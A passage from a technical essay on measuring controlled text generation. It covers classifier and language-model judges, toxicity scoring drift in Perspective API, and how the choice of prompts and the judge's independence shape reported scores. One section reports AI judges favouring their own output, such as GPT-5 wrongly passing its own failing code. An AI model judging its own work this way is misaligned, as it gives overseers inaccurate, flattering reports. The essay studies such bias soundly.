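| CTRL | 76.7 | 96.6 |
| GPT-2 tuned by reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 77.8 |

The two columns are on different scales, so the gap in each row is not the classifier's error. Three raters compared two texts, one from each of two systems, and chose the one that better showed the requested sentiment. They could also answer "both" or "neither", and the majority decided. The classifier had to label every text positive or negative.

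For unmodified GPT-2, this difference in format could account for the entire gap. Half of the requests were for positive text and half for negative, and the request has no effect on an uncontrolled model's output, so a classifier that must choose between the two will score it at about 50 per cent whatever it writes. The raters found negative sentiment in 34.8 per cent of cases and positive sentiment in 3.7 per cent, which, taken at face value, leaves about 61 per cent of the texts with no clear sentiment. A classifier that agreed with the raters on every clear text and divided the rest evenly between positive and negative would still score GPT-2 at 50 per cent.

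The gap between the classifier and human scores is harder to explain for the model tuned by reinforcement learning. It had learned to write only positive text, and the paper's detailed results give its human score on that task as 26.7. The table gives 13.3, half as much, probably because it counts a nonexistent negative half as zero. Even if the classifier had called half of the remaining texts positive, the model's classifier score would have been about 63, not 77.8. In the same pairs of texts, the raters gave full PPLM 84.4, almost 58 points more than the tuned model, while the classifier put the two systems within a point of each other.

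The 26.7 may be too low, however, because a mildly favourable text can lose to a gushing one and get no credit. PPLM's human score ranged from 61.1 to 84.4 depending on which baseline it was compared with. The samples were also small, with 45 texts from the reinforcement-learning model and 30 from CTRL. CTRL's classifier score was 20 points higher than its human score, a difference of only six texts.

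Researchers still differ on whether a judge may answer "none". *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and tells it to classify repetitive or broken text by whatever attribute still shows, and to answer "none" only if the text has no interpretable content. Under that rule, the word "wonderful" repeated over and over would count as positive. The paper scores fluency separately, so readers can catch this, but only if they look at both scores.

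PPLM's middle rows also contain evidence in favour of classifiers. Picking the best of several ordinary GPT-2 samples raised the human score from 19.3% to 41.5%, slightly above the 39.6% for the gradient push. Each percentage comes from 270 majority verdicts, so the two methods differ by about five verdicts and should be treated as equal. The selection used only the score of PPLM's small sentiment classifier, and it would not have doubled the human score if the classifier's score had been worthless on generated text. The selected texts also read better than the pushed ones, with an average fluency of 3.65 out of 5 against 2.79. A classifier can therefore be good enough to choose among samples from one model but still be poor at comparing models that write very differently.

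Selection can help only if some of the samples already have the attribute. GPT-2 seldom hit the desired topic by chance, so selection raised the human score for topics only from 11.1 to 15.8, while the push alone raised it to 46.9.

### What happens to toxicity flags after detoxification

The arithmetic above implies that flags become less trustworthy as a controller improves. Welbl and colleagues examined this with human raters. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried to reduce its toxicity with three methods, alone and in combination.

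One method was to filter the training data, removing every document that Perspective scored above a threshold, and train a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22 per cent of the documents. Another was to filter the output by sampling up to four continuations and returning the first that a separate BERT classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. The third was PPLM with a toxicity classifier. The strictest combination of all three methods reduced the unmodified model's toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts.

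For their human study, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations per setting, each up to 100 tokens long and ending with a complete sentence. High toxicity scores are rare after detoxification, so they included more high-scoring texts than a random draw would have and weighted the ratings to compensate. At least three of 49 annotators rated each text, judging whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. Welbl and colleagues counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and discarded the roughly 1 per cent of answers that were "not sure".

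The methods that lowered Perspective's average toxicity scores also lowered the average scores from human raters, and the two sets of scores ranked the methods in largely the same order. This is good evidence that the methods reduced toxicity and that Perspective's scores could be used to tell a strong method from a weak one.

Among the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, however, agreement was much lower. Annotators found fewer of these texts toxic as the detoxification got stronger, and after the strongest measures most of them were false positives. The two findings are compatible. In the table of error rates, too, the observed rate falls along with the true rate while a larger share of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier stays the same. So the high share of false positives doesn't prove that Perspective had become less accurate on the detoxified texts.

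Other results in the paper do not settle that question. The rank correlation between Perspective and the annotators fell from 0.49 for the unmodified model to 0.30 after the strictest data filter, and to 0.17 with the output filter added. But it rose to 0.49 when PPLM was added as well, and it was 0.59 for PPLM alone. The estimates for the strongest setting are also uncertain, since only three of its texts were in the highest score band.

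The false positives often contained the word "gay". After the strictest data filter, the word appeared in 30.2 per cent of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, compared with 4.1 per cent for the unmodified model. This share could have risen even if the filtered model used the word no more often, because removing most of the truly toxic outputs would leave a larger proportion that were flagged because of the word. Some of these outputs were correctly flagged. In a rough check of 50 continuations, one of the researchers judged 32 per cent to be false positives, 34 per cent toxic and 34 per cent unclear.

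Dialect had a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, some in African-American English and some in what the dataset calls White-aligned English. After the strictest data filter, the automatic toxicity probability was 0.22 for the African-American English prompts and 0.14 for the others. The annotators' average scores were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the standard errors for 100 texts per group. The automatic scores alone would have suggested a disparity that the annotators did not find.

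But human ratings are an imperfect standard. Agreement between annotators was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their instructions did not specify, for example, whether neutral reporting on a war or a quoted insult should count as toxic. Some of the apparent classifier error here is disagreement about what "toxic" means.

### DExperts and the ratings with ties

DExperts cut GPT-2's toxicity probability, as scored by Perspective, from 0.520 to 0.128. In Liu and colleagues' human evaluation, however, raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic. Much of this contrast could come from how Liu and colleagues counted the results, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Perspective greatly exaggerated the improvement.

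The toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations. The raters instead compared one random continuation from each system, with two pairs for each of 120 prompts, and could call the two equal. If every continuation from a system had the same independent chance of being toxic, probabilities of 0.520 and 0.128 would mean that 2.9 per cent of GPT-2 texts and 0.5 per cent of DExperts texts were toxic. In about 97 per cent of pairs, the two texts would then be either both toxic or both non-toxic. Raters who judged only toxicity would call those pairs ties, and DExperts would lead by a little over two percentage points.

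If raters respond only to toxicity, the margin equals the difference between the two rates, so a fall from 12 to 2 per cent would produce a margin of 10 points. The actual margin was larger, probably for two reasons. The true rates for single texts must be higher than 12 and 2 per cent because prompts differ in risk, and raters may have preferred the milder of two harmless texts. With 240 pairs, chance alone could also shift the margin by several points. The human result therefore fits a large reduction in toxicity but can't confirm the size that Perspective reported. To confirm it, people would have to label single texts as toxic or not, or read all 25 continuations of a prompt.

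### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a general language model for the label instead of training a classifier. The labels then don't depend on a single collection of reviews or comments, but researchers still need to measure the model's error rates. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on conversations between people and AI companions. The configurations flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations as harmful. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%. Newer models may do better, but with a false-alarm rate of 26%, a controller that removed all harm would still appear to leave it in about a quarter of the conversations.

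Whether machine-written text is harder to judge than human-written text can depend on the attribute. *CLIN* (2026) compared scores given by seven language models with human ratings of short Persian literary texts. For fluency, the average correlation was 0.30 on human-written texts and 0.36 on model-written ones. For creativity and emotion, agreement was considerably lower on the model-written texts. A judge validated on one attribute may therefore need validating again for another. *A Comparative Study* also points out that classifiers for the same attribute can disagree about which system is best.

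A single figure for agreement with people can also hide a consistent bias. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that seven language models were too quick to flag comments as toxic when the comments addressed someone as "you". People say "you" more often deep in a thread, so with the model Haiku as judge, toxicity seemed to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while in human raters' labels it fell by 0.12. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise. The paper also proves that a given value of Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, puts almost no constraint on such a trend. A judge like this would give a lower toxicity score to a controller that merely made the text more impersonal, even if it removed no insults.

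## When the judge is not independent of what it judges

A judge is independent of a controller if nobody used the judge, or anything that shares its mistakes, to build the controller, choose its settings or pick its outputs. Independence matters because a classifier that wrongly passes one text in ten does limited harm if its mistakes fall at random, but much more if the controller tends to produce the texts it wrongly passes.

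An invented example shows the size of the effect. One in ten texts from an uncontrolled model is favourable, and a classifier labels 90 per cent of favourable texts and 90 per cent of the others correctly. The controller samples ten texts and keeps one that the classifier passes, if there is one. Each text passes with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so at least one of the ten passes with probability 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86 per cent. But half of all passes are mistakes, so only 43 per cent of the kept texts are favourable. The reported success depends on who scores them:

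| Judge | Reported success |
|---|---|
| The classifier that picked the texts | 86% |
| Another classifier that shares half of its false passes | 61% |
| Another classifier with unrelated mistakes | 45% |

All three judges are equally accurate on ordinary text. In practice, a judge and a controller can become entangled in several ways:

- The same model guides the controller and scores the result, as in the top row.
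- The guide and the judge are different models that learned from the same labelled texts, so they share some mistakes.
- Researchers use the judge to choose a setting, such as the control strength, and then report that judge's score. They are selecting among settings instead of texts, but the judge's mistakes can influence the choice in the same way.
- The judge changes between two studies. Each score may be fair by itself, but the difference between them partly reflects the change of judge.

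### Film reviews on both sides

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the sentiment experts in DExperts on about 4,000 favourable and 4,000 unfavourable film reviews from SST-5. They scored the output with a ready-made Hugging Face classifier that they say was also trained on SST-5. If favourable reviews in SST-5 overuse some phrase, the expert trained on them learns to produce it, and the classifier learns to count it as a sign of favourable sentiment.

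They also used this classifier to sort the test prompts, to select training text for a rival method called DAPT, and to choose the control strength. They set the strength at α = 3.2 after plotting sentiment against fluency on 1,000 neutral prompts, which GPT-2 alone is about equally likely to continue positively or negatively. Beyond that value, further losses in fluency produced smaller gains in the target sentiment. Tuning the strength with the classifier probably inflated the score very little, since they tuned a single number and did not simply take the highest score. The risk of inflation is greater when researchers try hundreds of combinations of settings.

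If shared reviews explained DExperts' lead, other methods trained on SST-5 should have benefited too. The table shows how often the judge labelled continuations of neutral prompts as positive when the controller was set to positive.

| Method | Source of its sentiment training | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | SST-5 film reviews | 94.5% |
| GeDi | IMDB film reviews | 86.0% |
| DAPT | Web pages selected with the judge | 77.2% |
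| CTRL | Amazon product reviews | 61.8% |
| PPLM | SST-5 film reviews | 52.7% |

PPLM used the same reviews as the judge but barely beat plain GPT-2, which scored 50.0. When Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi on SST-5, its results got slightly worse. Human raters also preferred DExperts to GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM in 62 to 78 per cent of comparisons when the task was to continue favourable prompts unfavourably. So shared data can't explain all of DExperts' lead, but it could explain some of the eight points between DExperts and GeDi. Rescoring the texts with a classifier trained on different data would help to show how much.

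Dathathri and colleagues separated the two roles more, training PPLM's guiding classifier on SST-5 reviews and the judge on IMDB reviews. This makes the judge less likely to repeat the guiding classifier's mistakes about particular sentences. But both were trained on film reviews, so both may rate a text on another subject as positive because it uses a critic's enthusiastic vocabulary.

### How optimisation finds a classifier's mistakes

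A classifier is trained on real text, but it gives a score to any input. In a linear classifier, such as PPLM's sentiment layer, the score is a weighted sum of the language model's internal numbers. Pushing those numbers further in the direction of the weights keeps raising the score, even far beyond the values that real text produces, so PPLM needs its two restraints.

*The Illusion of Control*, from August 2026, tested what happens without them. Its system turns a restaurant review into a code, with 32 numbers for each of four attributes: sentiment, cuisine, tense and the writer's gender. Small internal classifiers read the attributes from the code, and a language model learns to write the review back from it. A user has only the requested labels and no review to encode, so the system needs another way to get a code. The study compared three:

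- *Classifier inversion* adjusts the code for 50 steps to make the internal classifiers predict the requested labels.
- *Reference encoding* uses the code of one real review that has those labels.
- *The label prior* is a small network trained to predict the average code of reviews with those labels.

Inversion succeeded by its own standard, since the internal classifiers found the requested labels in the codes. The study judged the generated text with separate classifiers from the benchmark. On that test, inversion got between 41.5 and 46.9 per cent of the attributes right across four language models. Guessing would get 42.5 per cent right, because cuisine has five options and each of the other attributes has two. The next table compares methods on the same combinations of attributes for two of the models. The middle column shows results with an added penalty for codes far from those of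 real reviews.

| Language model | Inversion | Inversion with penalty | Label prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 43.0% | 57.5% | 67.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 41.5% | 52.9% | 81.7% |

The gain from the penalty is good evidence that inversion failed because it produced codes unlike any the language model had trained on. On GPT-2 the penalty also cut perplexity from about 132 to about 20. Distinct-2, the diversity measure, fell from 0.50 to about 0.30, so the broken text had scored as more diverse.

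The benchmark's classifiers have to assign a label even to gibberish, and their defaults are negative, male, present tense and a cuisine other than American. In one test, the training data left out a single combination (negative, male, American and present tense), which matches three of the four defaults. Inversion on LLaMA scored 64 per cent on that combination, averaged over five training runs, although the text had a perplexity of about 1,180. It scored 41 per cent on the other 39 combinations.

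The study also reports a test, described as free of this problem, in which half of the 40 combinations were left out of training. Inversion on LLaMA scored 50.8 per cent on the omitted half, against 69.5 for the label prior. But inversion scored only 34.5 on the other half, and its average across the two halves is 42.6, almost exactly chance. The 50.8 probably reflects which labels fell into the omitted half. If so, the comparison understates the prior's advantage.

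In a further experiment on sentiment alone, one classifier scored inversion at 50.0 per cent and another at 91.6 per cent on the same kind of degraded text. The study's explanation for the higher score, that the classifier defaults to "positive", can't be complete. A classifier that always answered "positive" would get every negative request wrong, but this one got 83 per cent of them right, so some trace of the requested sentiment must have survived. The text was still very poor, with a perplexity of 432 compared with 17 for reference encoding.

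As a further check, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 judged 20 GPT-2 texts per method. It counted how many of three attributes (gender was left out) each text showed, and rated the writing.

| Source of the code | Attributes shown, out of 3 | Fluent | Degraded | Word salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion | 0.80 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Reference encoding | 1.90 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Label prior | 2.45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

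The chance score is about 1.2. Inversion scored below chance because this judge could mark an attribute as absent, while the classifiers had to pick a label. One inversion output repeated "class" and "kids" over and over. The degraded texts, such as fragments of city news, were grammatical but off topic.

This experiment used an uncommon design and removed the usual restraints, so it doesn't show that classifier-guided controllers generally write gibberish. But restraints don't guarantee control. In the benchmark's published results, PPLM scored 42.5 per cent, exactly chance, when controlling all four attributes together.

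### Perspective API as a moving standard

Much of the field has measured toxicity with Perspective API, run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw retrained the model repeatedly and did not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. In February 2023, 11,676 of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts counted as toxic, down from 21,744 in the published data.

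They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in the ranking. Less toxic models rank higher, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd although its texts had not changed.

Such changes can create the appearance of progress. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, slightly worse than the 0.314 that Liu and colleagues had published for DExperts. Rescoring with the newer version lowered UDDIA's figure to 0.236. Anyone who compared that with the old figure for DExperts would have reported that UDDIA was better by almost 0.08. Yet when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the competing methods as well, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than it had before. The newer version may well have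 been more accurate, since Jigsaw retrained the model to fix known weaknesses, but its scores can't be compared with those of the older version.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. A developer who uses Perspective for both lacks an independent judge. The filter removes text that Perspective wrongly flags, so the model learns to avoid such text and its score improves. Welbl and colleagues' strictest data filter worked this way, although their human raters confirmed that toxicity fell.

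Hartmann and colleagues also list DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's labels, but people labelled the comments used to train its toxicity specialists. The description fits the rival method DAPT, which Liu and colleagues trained on the 2 per cent of web documents that Perspective scored as least toxic. Dependence on the judge can inflate a method's score, but DAPT still did worse than DExperts, with a toxicity probability of 0.360 compared with 0.128.

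Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February.

Researchers can no longer use Perspective's older versions, so nobody can recompute the scores that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020 or those for DExperts in 2021. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score a new controller with it or check a published toxicity probability by rescoring the texts. Researchers can still compare methods with a new judge if the generated texts were released. Hartmann and colleagues have also archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to check how closely a successor matches Perspective on those texts, but not to score new continuations.

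Some replacements have similar problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it may share some of Perspective's mistakes. The name of OpenAI's moderation service always refers to the latest version, so the underlying model can change unannounced. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible and open models with fixed version numbers. They also ask researchers who use a language model as a judge to publish its settings and instructions.

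### Language models as the replacement

Even recent language-model judges agree only moderately with people on some tasks. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, mostly at low reasoning settings. On news summaries, the judges' average score had a Kendall's τ of about 0.5 with expert ratings. Kendall's τ compares two rankings, and without ties, a value of 0.5 means they order three out of four pairs the same way.

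The judges decided whether answers in medical conversations met a stated criterion. Their majority verdict scored at most 0.69 on macro F1, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, but physicians also disagree about these conversations.

The wording of the instructions, or rubric, also changes the verdicts:

- *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that differed in wording but not in meaning. Agreement fell on all four tasks, even after allowing for the variation between identical runs, and on two the fall was large enough to matter in practice.
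- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording reversed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases, a small sample.
- *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales and converted the answers back. This never improved a judge's agreement with its original ratings in 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and no judge was fully immune.
- *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion itself, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8 per cent of verdicts changed in the Gemma condition and 32.2 per cent in the LLaMA condition. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so imperfect reversals may explain some of the failures.

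The last result suggests an easy check for controlled generation. Researchers can ask the judge in separate runs whether a text is favourable and whether it is unfavourable, then count how often it answers yes to both.

A language-model judge may also lack independence because it is related to the model that wrote the text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers in pairs. A judge might prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the study compared how different judges treated the same family. Judges gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. They also assigned higher probability to their own family's text, about twice as much per token on average. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent.

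Studies differ on which model families show the preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, whereas Awuni and colleagues' data showed a small preference in Llama. When all the controllers steer the same base model, much of the effect should cancel out. It matters more when a study compares, say, a steered Llama with a prompted GPT and uses another GPT as judge. A controller that makes text less predictable might also get a lower score just for that reason.

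When a judge compares two answers, their order can also affect the verdict. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 55.4 per cent of Awuni and colleagues' pairs, though these were older models and current ones may be more consistent. Researchers can run both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but this discards any real preference the judge had.

### Would a stronger judge be enough?

A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes for a controller to exploit. In the ten-sample example, raising the classifier's accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent changes the reported success to 68 per cent and the true success to 62 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 43 points to about 6.

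Harder selection can reopen the gap between the measured and true success rates. Suppose only one text in a hundred is favourable and the controller uses the 99-per-cent classifier to pick from a hundred samples. Half of all passes are then mistakes, and the measured success rate is again 86 per cent, while the true rate is 43 per cent. The accuracy a judge needs therefore depends on how rare the attribute is and how many samples the controller chooses from.

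Even an accurate judge can favour its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass given tests, which a program could check. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of verdicts correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. The ratio is high partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code, and the absolute number of errors was small. A plausible reason for the bias is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code misunderstands it again when judging. On a medical benchmark without objective answers, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

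In *JudgeSense*, the number of parameters also did not predict which models within a family gave steadier verdicts when the wording changed.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. But agreement within a panel is poor evidence that the panel is right. Han and Kim had a language model rewrite the parts of the rubric on which their five judges disagreed most. On the news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change.

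## How the choice of prompts decides the score

The same controller can get very different scores on different prompts, even with a perfect, independent judge. Without any control, a language model will probably write something favourable after "The best day of my life was", but probably not after "The worst meal I ever had was". A control score therefore depends partly on how often the model would have produced the attribute anyway.

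Neutral prompts lean neither way without control. From an opposed prompt, the uncontrolled model nearly always produces the opposite of what the user requests.

### One controller, two scores

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on both kinds of prompt. They collected 100,000 prompts from OpenWebText, a large set of web pages, and had GPT-2 continue each one 25 times. A sentiment classifier labelled the continuations, and they used the labels to build three groups:

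- 5,000 neutral prompts, with 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25
- 2,500 negative prompts, with no positive continuations
- 2,500 positive prompts, with 24 or 25 positive continuations

The negative prompts are opposed to the target sentiment when the controller is set to positive. The table shows the percentage of continuations that the classifier labelled positive at that setting.

| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts |
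|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 50.02 | 0.00 |
| DExperts, large specialists | 94.46 | 36.42 |
| GeDi | 86.01 | 26.80 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.83 | 43.80 |
| DAPT | 77.24 | 14.17 |
| CTRL | 61.81 | 18.88 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.72 | 4.43 |

The two columns in each row use the same judge, length limit and controller, and differ only in their prompts. When set to positive, DExperts succeeded on about 95 per cent of neutral prompts but just over a third of negative ones. The drop was smaller when it was set to negative, with success on 96 per cent of neutral prompts and 64 per cent of positive ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that turning a positive opening negative is easier than the reverse.

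GPT-2's scores follow from how Liu and colleagues chose the prompts, since 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25 is about half. Fresh continuations of the negative prompts would probably include a few positive ones. A prompt that produces 3 per cent positive continuations in the long run still has a 47 per cent chance of producing none in 25 tries. Some of each controller's score on negative prompts may therefore come from luck in the original sorting. The effect is probably only a few points, because the anti-expert version of DExperts scored just 4.43 on these prompts.

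The choice of prompts also changes the ranking. The positive expert, used without the base model or the anti-expert, scores almost 15 points below DExperts on neutral prompts but 7 points above it on negative ones. Liu and colleagues observed that the sentiment experts tend to turn every text towards films. This may make their output depend less on an unfavourable opening, but readers might not want a continuation that changes the subject.

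Neutral prompts can also hide differences between strong controllers. DExperts with small, medium and large specialists scored between 94.3 and 94.6 on neutral prompts, but 31.6, 33.2 and 36.4 on negative ones.

### What five tries can do

A program with no steering method can match DExperts on neutral prompts. It samples five continuations from the ordinary model and returns one that the judge labels positive, if there is one. When half of all continuations are positive, the chance that all five are negative is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent, so the program succeeds 96.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than DExperts.

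The same program rarely succeeds on opposed prompts. If the model writes one positive continuation in a hundred, the program has a 4.9 per cent chance of getting at least one in five tries, and it would need 45 tries to match DExperts' 36.42 per cent.

A score of about 95 per cent on neutral prompts shows that a controller can choose between two kinds of text that the model already writes equally often. It is therefore weak evidence that the controller can make the model write what it otherwise wouldn't. That level of control may be enough for a user whose prompts are all neutral, and resampling would be a reasonable way to get it. But a user who needs a polite reply to an angry letter needs evidence from opposed prompts.

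### Do neutral prompts isolate the controller's effect?

Defenders of neutral prompts can reply that an experiment should start from a balanced position. At 50 per cent the score can move in either direction, and a small push changes it more than it would near 0 or 100. They can also argue that scores on opposed prompts mix the strength of the controller with the strength of the prompt's own influence on the text.

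There is good support for part of this argument. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled how steering combines with the text that a model has already read. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes/no questions about whether it would say certain things, such as statements typical of a narcissist. Before each question they placed up to 128 examples of answers in that persona, and they also added a steering vector of varying size. In their model, the odds of an answer that fits the persona follow

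log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the size of the steering vector, b is the model's initial leaning, and N is the number of examples. The constants a, γ and α come from fitting the data, and this α is not a control strength. Steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the context, so it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For steering sizes not used in the fitting, the fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the language model's average behaviour.

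If DExperts worked like this, it would multiply the odds by about 17, the factor needed to go from even odds to its neutral score of 94.46 per cent. The next table applies that factor to prompts with different uncontrolled rates and compares the results with taking the best of five samples.

| Success without control | Best of five | Odds multiplied by 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 94.4% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 81.0% |
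| 5% | 22.6% | 47.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 14.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The two methods look equally good at 50 per cent, but at 1 per cent the push succeeds three times as often. The same push succeeds between 2 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. A score on neutral prompts can therefore measure the push, but converting it into a success rate for real use requires knowing how real prompts lean.

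The calculation also suggests that DExperts may push at least as hard on opposed prompts as on others. A factor of 17 would produce its score of 36.42 per cent if about 3 per cent of GPT-2's fresh continuations of the negative prompts were positive, which is plausible given how Liu and colleagues picked those prompts.

But a fixed factor doesn't describe every controller. Starting from the same 3 per cent, the positive expert's score on neutral prompts predicts about 12 per cent success on negative prompts, but it scored 43.80. GeDi also did better than predicted, with 26.80 instead of 17. These predictions are rough because they treat all the negative prompts as equally difficult, but that alone can't explain an error of 32 points.

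Bigelow and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they fitted averages, tested short answers and found a few models that steering did not clearly affect. Averages can hide inputs on which steering backfires, like those in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The best answer to the objection is to report results on both neutral prompts, which measure the size of steering's push, and opposed prompts, which test whether that push is large enough.

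### How opposed is an opposed prompt?

Scores on opposed prompts can also mislead, because some of these prompts are harder than others. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) tested sentiment control only on opposed prompts. Its controller runs the model with and without an added sentence that describes the desired text, then amplifies the difference between the two sets of logits. The prompts were the first 32 tokens of each of 2,000 film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, and the controller had to continue each one with 64 tokens of the opposite sentiment.

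PREADD succeeded 62 to 63 per cent of the time and DExperts 36 per cent, but these rates are little help in judging which controller is stronger without the rates for the uncontrolled models. PREADD's uncontrolled model, OPT-6.7B, already succeeded 14 to 17 per cent of the time, because a review that begins badly can still turn favourable. PREADD multiplied the odds of success by 8 to 10, less than the factor of 17 for DExperts on neutral prompts. The studies used different models, judges and lengths, so the larger factor doesn't show that DExperts is stronger.

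Pei and colleagues also tested toxicity on two sets of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, one chosen at random and one made up of the most toxic prompts. The table gives the average Perspective score of the continuations.

| Method | Random prompts | Most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled OPT-6.7B | 0.152 | 0.375 |
| FUDGE, which uses a separate classifier | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| PREADD with a fixed sentence | 0.134 | 0.299 |

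On random prompts, FUDGE and PREADD score almost the same. On the most toxic prompts, PREADD lowers the score by 20 per cent and FUDGE by only 5 per cent. Testing only on random prompts would therefore give no reason to choose PREADD, even though control matters most on the toxic ones.

A prompt that works against the target sentiment for one model may be close to neutral for another. In *From Black Box to Controller*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that Gemma-2-2B, without any control, continued their negative prompts with positive text 41 per cent of the time. Their controller, NeuroSteer, which amplifies selected features inside the network, raised this to 74 per cent, a much smaller gain than a rise from zero would have been.

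Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret. NeuroSteer made up to 99 per cent of continuations positive after negative prompts, while the same table lists the published figure of 36.42 per cent for DExperts. But Chen and colleagues tested NeuroSteer with a different classifier and prompts from another source. Their row for uncontrolled GPT-2 matches Liu and colleagues' figures exactly, including the 0.00 per cent of positive continuations after negative prompts. So the table doesn't show how often GPT-2 would have written positive text after the prompts used for NeuroSteer. Much of the 63-point lead could come from easier prompts or a classifier that labels text positive more readily.

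### When prompts take a classifier out of its depth

Prompts also determine what kind of text a classifier receives. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects the simplest way to control generation with a classifier, which is to sample several texts and keep one that the classifier accepts.

For a prompt h, let p_h(x) be the probability that the model writes text x, and let p\*(clean | x) be the true probability that x is not toxic. Ideal control would draw texts in proportion to

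p_h(x) · p\*(clean | x)

Nobody knows p\*, so a trained classifier estimates it. Training makes the estimate accurate on average over the training texts, which might be comments on news sites. But each prompt gives a different p_h, and a user can choose a prompt that leads to texts on which the estimate is poor.

Much of the trouble comes from shortcuts that classifiers learn. If toxic comments on a forum contain more grammatical mistakes than civil ones, a classifier may learn to associate good grammar with civility and label grammatical insults from a language model as civil.

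As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose training on several groups of text, called environments, and looking for a single classifier that is the best possible in every group. If grammar predicts toxicity on one site but not on another, such a classifier cannot rely on grammar. Finding it exactly is too hard computationally, so training adds a penalty when the classifier behaves differently across environments.

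The method needs environments in which the shortcuts differ. Comments may come with useful labels, such as the site where someone posted them. Otherwise, Zheng and colleagues' procedure EVIAN creates groups in three steps:

1. Destroy the meaning of each comment, for example by scrambling its words or keeping only information such as the commenter's identity.
2. Train a classifier to predict toxicity from what remains. It can succeed only through shortcuts.
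3. Put comments with similar predictions in the same group.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial shortcut. They had GPT-3 add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data and to the non-toxic comments in the test data. An ordinary classifier was right on only 6 per cent of the test comments, far worse than guessing. The best version with the penalty reached 16 per cent, so it relied on the shortcut less, but still heavily.

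Classifiers trained on real news comments were tested on text by GPT-3, with human labels as the standard. GPT-3 wrote one set of texts from 200 RealToxicityPrompts openings and the other from a template in which a member of some profession makes a controversial or hateful statement during a heated conversation. The ordinary classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection, was 0.54 on the first set and 0.16 on the second. Perspective's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, also fell from 0.36 to 0.15. Both measures depend partly on how common toxic text is in each set, so the drops may exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

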